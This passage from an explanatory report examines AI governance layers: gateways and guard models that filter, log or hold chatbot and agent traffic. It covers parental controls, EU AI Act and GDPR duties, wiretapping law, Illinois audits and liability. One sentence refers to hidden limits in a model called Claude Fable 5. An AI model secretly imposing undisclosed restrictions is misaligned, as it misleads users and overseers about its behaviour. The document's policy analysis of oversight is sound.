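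A parent's authority over a child also has limits. A small child may need a chatbot that the parent can fully supervise. But a 16-year-old might ask one about being gay, or about a parent who hits them, and a tool that showed the parent every conversation could put the teenager in danger. A layer could instead report only urgent risks, though it would sometimes raise a false alarm or miss a real emergency. Another compromise is to let older teenagers remove a rule but notify the parent when they do.

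Software that a child can't remove can also be used against adults. A controlling husband could install the same tool on his wife's phone and read what she asks a chatbot about leaving him. Parental tools should therefore show clearly on the device that they are running, even though a child will then also know what to avoid.

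## What the law requires, permits and could compel

Current AI law gives companies several reasons to run a governance layer, though it rarely mentions one. Privacy and wiretapping laws restrict what the layer may read. Neither the EU's AI Act nor Illinois's new audit law clearly requires a provider to let an outsider enforce rules on its live traffic, but a few legal powers in Europe could lead to such a requirement.

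### Duties on companies that use AI

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit. An AI agent that handles a shop's refunds would not normally count as high-risk.

Often one company trains the model behind such a system, and another builds hiring software on it and sells that software. The Act calls both companies providers, the first of a model and the second of a system, so "system maker" is a clearer name for the second. The employer that uses the software is the deployer. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists the deployer's duties, and a governance layer can help with some of them.

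| Duty | What a layer can do | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the system's instructions for use | Restrict who uses the system and for which tasks | Understanding the instructions |
| Assign human oversight | Hold a result until a person has reviewed it | Finding people with the competence, training and authority to overrule the system |
| Monitor the system, and suspend it if it may be dangerous | Flag odd results and cut off access at one point | Deciding to suspend it, then telling the system maker and the authorities |
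| Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months | Keep a separate copy of the traffic | Deciding how much private text to store |
| Tell workers before using the system on them | Nothing | All of it |

A gateway that automatically blocks bad results does not satisfy the oversight duty, because the Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people.

The logging duty covers only logs that the high-risk system generates and the deployer controls. XSOC Corp, a US security company that sells a governance layer, claims in its *Response to Consultation* that Article 12 of the Act requires tamper-evident logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it doesn't mention tamper evidence.

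None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers said that technical standards were late and national authorities were unprepared. A hiring system already on the market in December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

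A layer can also cause a legal problem for the deployer. Suppose an employer adds a gateway that rewrites its hiring system's assessments of candidates. If the system's instructions don't allow this, the employer may breach its duty to follow them. If the change is substantial enough, the law treats the employer as the system's maker, with much heavier duties. A gateway that only holds or blocks results carries less of this risk.

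People who use AI for purely personal purposes have none of the deployer's duties, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Someone who filters her own chatbot therefore does not have to keep logs.

### What financial regulators expect

A bank can meet the AI Act's monitoring duty by following the internal-governance rules of EU financial law. Those rules cover outside suppliers. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a financial firm stays fully responsible when it relies on a supplier's technology. If the technology supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm and its regulator rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and the firm must have a plan for leaving the supplier.

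A model that a bank reaches through an API probably counts as such a technology service. This puts indirect pressure on model providers to accept audit clauses, since refusing one may lose them the bank's most important work. But the right to audit a provider does not include the right to filter its answers. A gateway is more useful for the exit plan, because it lets the bank test a second model in advance and switch to it.

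US banking regulators likewise hold banks responsible for what their suppliers do, but they have been less specific about AI. According to XSOC, their April 2026 guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, formally excludes generative and agentic AI, but the regulators still expect banks to govern both. US banks therefore have to control their chatbots and agents without a detailed official standard.

XSOC was responding to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that makes recommendations to financial regulators. XSOC wants the board to recommend governance layers that work across providers, so that a failure at one provider does not disable a bank's controls. The argument is reasonable, but XSOC would profit from the recommendation. If most banks chose the same gateway vendor, that vendor would become a new shared point of failure. XSOC cites the March attack on LiteLLM, though as a lesson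 about storing fewer passwords and keys.

### What the layer may read

Almost every call through a gateway contains personal data, so in Europe the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. The company that decides why and how to inspect the traffic is the controller. A vendor that runs the gateway for that company is a processor and may use the text only as the company instructs. The vendor also needs the company's permission before passing the text to another processor, such as the host of a guard model.

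A vendor that uses customers' prompts to train its own guard model has chosen its own purpose for them, so it becomes a controller for that use and needs a separate legal basis. A company should therefore check the contract for phrases such as "to improve our services".

The Omnibus added a rule that lets companies use sensitive data to find bias, but only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work. They must delete the data afterwards and may not let other parties access it. A guard model might, for example, block messages that mention one religion more often than messages that mention another, which a company can't easily detect without sensitive data. A company could probably use such data to test its own guard model, but not a vendor's if that meant sending the data to the vendor.

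Wiretapping law depends mainly on consent. US federal law generally allows interception if one party to a communication agrees, while California often requires all parties to agree. For an internal tool, a clear policy that staff have accepted will often be enough.

A shop's public chatbot is a harder case, because a hired gateway vendor might count as an eavesdropper on the shop's customers. Courts in California disagree about when it does. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge let a lawsuit proceed over Google's AI software for customer-service calls. The judge found it enough that Google could allegedly use the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it had done so. On that reasoning, a vendor is safer if it has no way to use the text for itself. The shop should also tell visitors before the chat starts that another company will process what they write.

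The husband who secretly reads his wife's chatbot conversations would probably break even the more lenient federal rule if he captured them as they happened, because nobody in the conversation consented.

Employers face further limits. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company read an engineer's private messages on a work account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they had not established whether the company had told him in advance how far its monitoring would go. In Germany, a works council (the employees' elected representatives) generally has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. The AI Act leaves such protections in place and lets member states add more.

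The gateway can itself become a high-risk system under the Act, whose list includes AI meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A guard model that looks for card numbers has a different purpose, but if a company used it to rank employees by how sensibly they use AI, the company would probably have to meet the high-risk rules for its governance layer.

### What model providers have to hand over

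The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give information to companies that plan to build systems on it. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum:

- the tasks the model is meant for, and the kinds of system it can go into
- the provider's acceptable-use policy
- the model's architecture, number of parameters and licence
- the formats and maximum sizes of inputs and outputs
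- how the model can interact with outside software, and what a developer needs to integrate it
- information about the training data, where applicable

The information listed in the annex would help someone build a gateway, but all of it is description. The annex does not mention raw reasoning, activations or a way to stop an answer. The duty is also owed only to system makers, so an employer that only uses finished hiring software can't rely on it.

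System makers that don't get what the law entitles them to can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened in July. They have to identify themselves, which may discourage a small company from complaining about a provider it depends on. They can complain about missing documentation, for instance, but a provider's refusal to support an outside check would not by itself break any of the rules the channel covers.

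The European Commission's *Article 25* goes further for high-risk systems, requiring a company that supplies a model, tool or service for such a system to sign a written agreement with the system maker. The agreement must specify the information and "technical access" that the system maker needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These provisions apply on the same delayed timetable as the deployer's duties.

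How much access this includes is unsettled. The maker of a credit-scoring system might argue that it can't oversee the system properly without the model's raw reasoning. The model's provider could reply that the reasoning is a trade secret and a summary is enough. The Act protects trade secrets and ties the required access to the generally acknowledged state of the art. If no major provider releases raw reasoning, a system maker will struggle to show that the state of the art includes it.

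A separate rule covers a company that turns another provider's general-purpose system into a high-risk one, for example by using an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants. The original provider then has to provide documentation, information about known failure modes and targeted access for testing. But it can avoid all of this by including one sentence in its terms that clearly prohibits customers from using its system that way.

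Gateway vendors fit awkwardly into these roles. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the European policy institute CERRE, points out that real supply chains are often more complex than the Act's categories. A vendor has to sign the written agreement if its gateway forms part of the high-risk system, but apparently not if the employer hires it separately, because the agreement is with the system maker. Free, open-source gateways are exempt.

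### Powers that reach a running model

Ansari observes that the compute thresholds in AI rules apply to a model's training, not to its use. One new European rule does cover how a model behaves in use. From December 2, 2026, the Omnibus bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems designed to produce such material, as well as systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lack adequate safeguards. Examples of safeguards include runtime checks on prompts and content filters.

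This legal duty to control outputs falls on whoever puts the system on the market. The rule does not specify who has to run the filter, so a company that builds an image app could probably hire an outside vendor for part of the work. Nobody can use the rule to force an independent filter on a provider that has its own adequate safeguards.

The Commission has broader powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it can demand access to a model through its API or source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. If the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to reduce that risk. The Commission can also request that the provider restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

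Article 93 does not list the possible risk-reduction measures, so the Commission could try to request an outside layer, though a provider would probably argue that its own safeguards were enough. A negotiated arrangement is more plausible. If a provider under investigation offered to let an independent body check certain actions, the Commission could make that promise legally binding. The Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office a similar power over the AI systems it supervises directly. The office can also order access to those systems, appoint outside auditors to help it monitor compliance, and impose daily penalties on a company that breaks a binding promise.

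A legislature could require a layer outright. In the United States, a law that made providers block answers under rules the government wrote would face a First Amendment challenge, the same obstacle Keller describes for social media. Courts have not settled how far the amendment protects a model's answers.

### Audits and voluntary promises

US states have concentrated on disclosure and inspection. California and New York require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Illinois followed in July 2026 and added an outside check. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, describes this as a move from disclosure to independent verification.

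Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain how it works. The law's main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations. From January 1, 2028, each has to follow these steps:

1. It writes and publishes a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.
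2. It hires an independent auditor with technical expertise in the safety of such models.
3. Once a year, the auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, and explains any failures.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

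The auditor checks the developer against a framework that the developer wrote. Sawaf criticizes the companies' voluntary safety policies on similar grounds, but with an audit, a developer can no longer be the only judge of whether it followed its own policy. The audit also covers only catastrophic risks, so it would probably not have applied to the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5, which endangered nobody.

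Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share.

California also passed laws in 2026 on independent verification and on AI auditors, so Illinois may not remain the only state where outsiders check a developer's claims.

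The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker than any of these laws because it is voluntary. Companies can interpret its pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator in different ways, as the evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI show. A company that dropped its auditor would not breach any duty under the accord itself. US consumer-protection law can treat a false public promise as deception, but a regulator would have to prove that the promise misled consumers in a way that mattered to them.

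| Instrument | What it gives outsiders | Does it reach the running model? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation for system makers | Descriptions of the model | No | Yes |
| EU technical access for high-risk systems | Whatever the written agreement specifies | Possibly | From December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU evaluations of general-purpose models | Access for the Commission and its experts | Inspection only, but it can lead to restrictions or withdrawal | Yes |
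| EU ban on intimate images and abuse material | No access | Yes, through safeguards on the system | From December 2026 |
| Illinois audit | Access for an auditor and a redacted public report | No | From 2028 |
| White House accord | Work with an auditor or evaluator | No | No |

### Interoperability law

Interoperability law requires a company to open its product to other companies' products. It has begun to affect AI, mostly by helping AI assistants gain access to other services. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Markets Act to specify how Google must share Android features used by its Gemini assistant with competing AI services. That could help an independent assistant on a phone, but it would not give an outside filter access to Gemini or ChatGPT.

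The Digital Markets Act could in principle go further because it covers "virtual assistants" as well as operating systems. The Commission would first have to designate a particular assistant as an important gateway between businesses and users, and it designated none in its first round of designations in 2023. If it did designate one, a filter's developer would still have to show that the interoperability duty covers access to a user's conversation.

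The EU's Data Act helps customers leave a cloud service or use several at once, partly by requiring open interfaces. If a model's API counts as such a service, these rules could help a gateway move traffic between providers. The GDPR's right to data portability can help individuals move personal data they have given a chatbot into their own store. Both laws make switching easier, but neither lets customers impose their own rules on a provider they keep using.

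### Who pays for a wrong decision

If a governance layer fails to block a harmful answer, the company that offers the chatbot to the public will usually be sued first. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company that blamed its gateway would probably lose too.

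The company could then try to recover the money from the gateway vendor or the model provider, depending on the contracts. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at an amount tied to the fees the customer has paid. A customer that pays $10,000 a year for a gateway might recover no more than that after a $500,000 loss. An open-source gateway usually comes with no warranty.

An injured person may have a claim that doesn't depend on these contracts. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. A person who suffers injury or property damage must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The maker of a defective component, which might include a gateway vendor, can also be liable. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a misinformed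 air passenger or a shop that paid a wrong refund couldn't use it.

The law on wrongful blocks is less settled. Suppose a gateway stops an agent from messaging an emergency contact, as in Baracaldo's example, and the user comes to harm. The user's family might sue the company for choosing the rule or the vendor for a faulty guard model. US law protects some makers of filtering software. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), a federal appeals court held that a security company was immune from a lawsuit by a company whose software it had blocked. The same court later refused that protection where a filter allegedly blocked a competitor's product for commercial reasons. In both cases the plaintiff was a company whose software had been blocked, so the rulings offer little guidance about a user harmed because a message never arrived.

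A publicly mandated layer would make responsibility even harder to assign. A provider could say that the law left it no choice, and many countries limit lawsuits against public bodies. Anyone who proposes such a layer should specify who compensates people for its mistakes.

A layer's log can also increase the liability of the company that keeps it. Under the AI Act, a deployer with reason to think that a high-risk system is dangerous will have to suspend its use. Suppose the gateway flagged the same dangerous fault 40 times and nobody read the flags. A court might decide that the company had been warned, even if the log also contained 10,000 false alarms.
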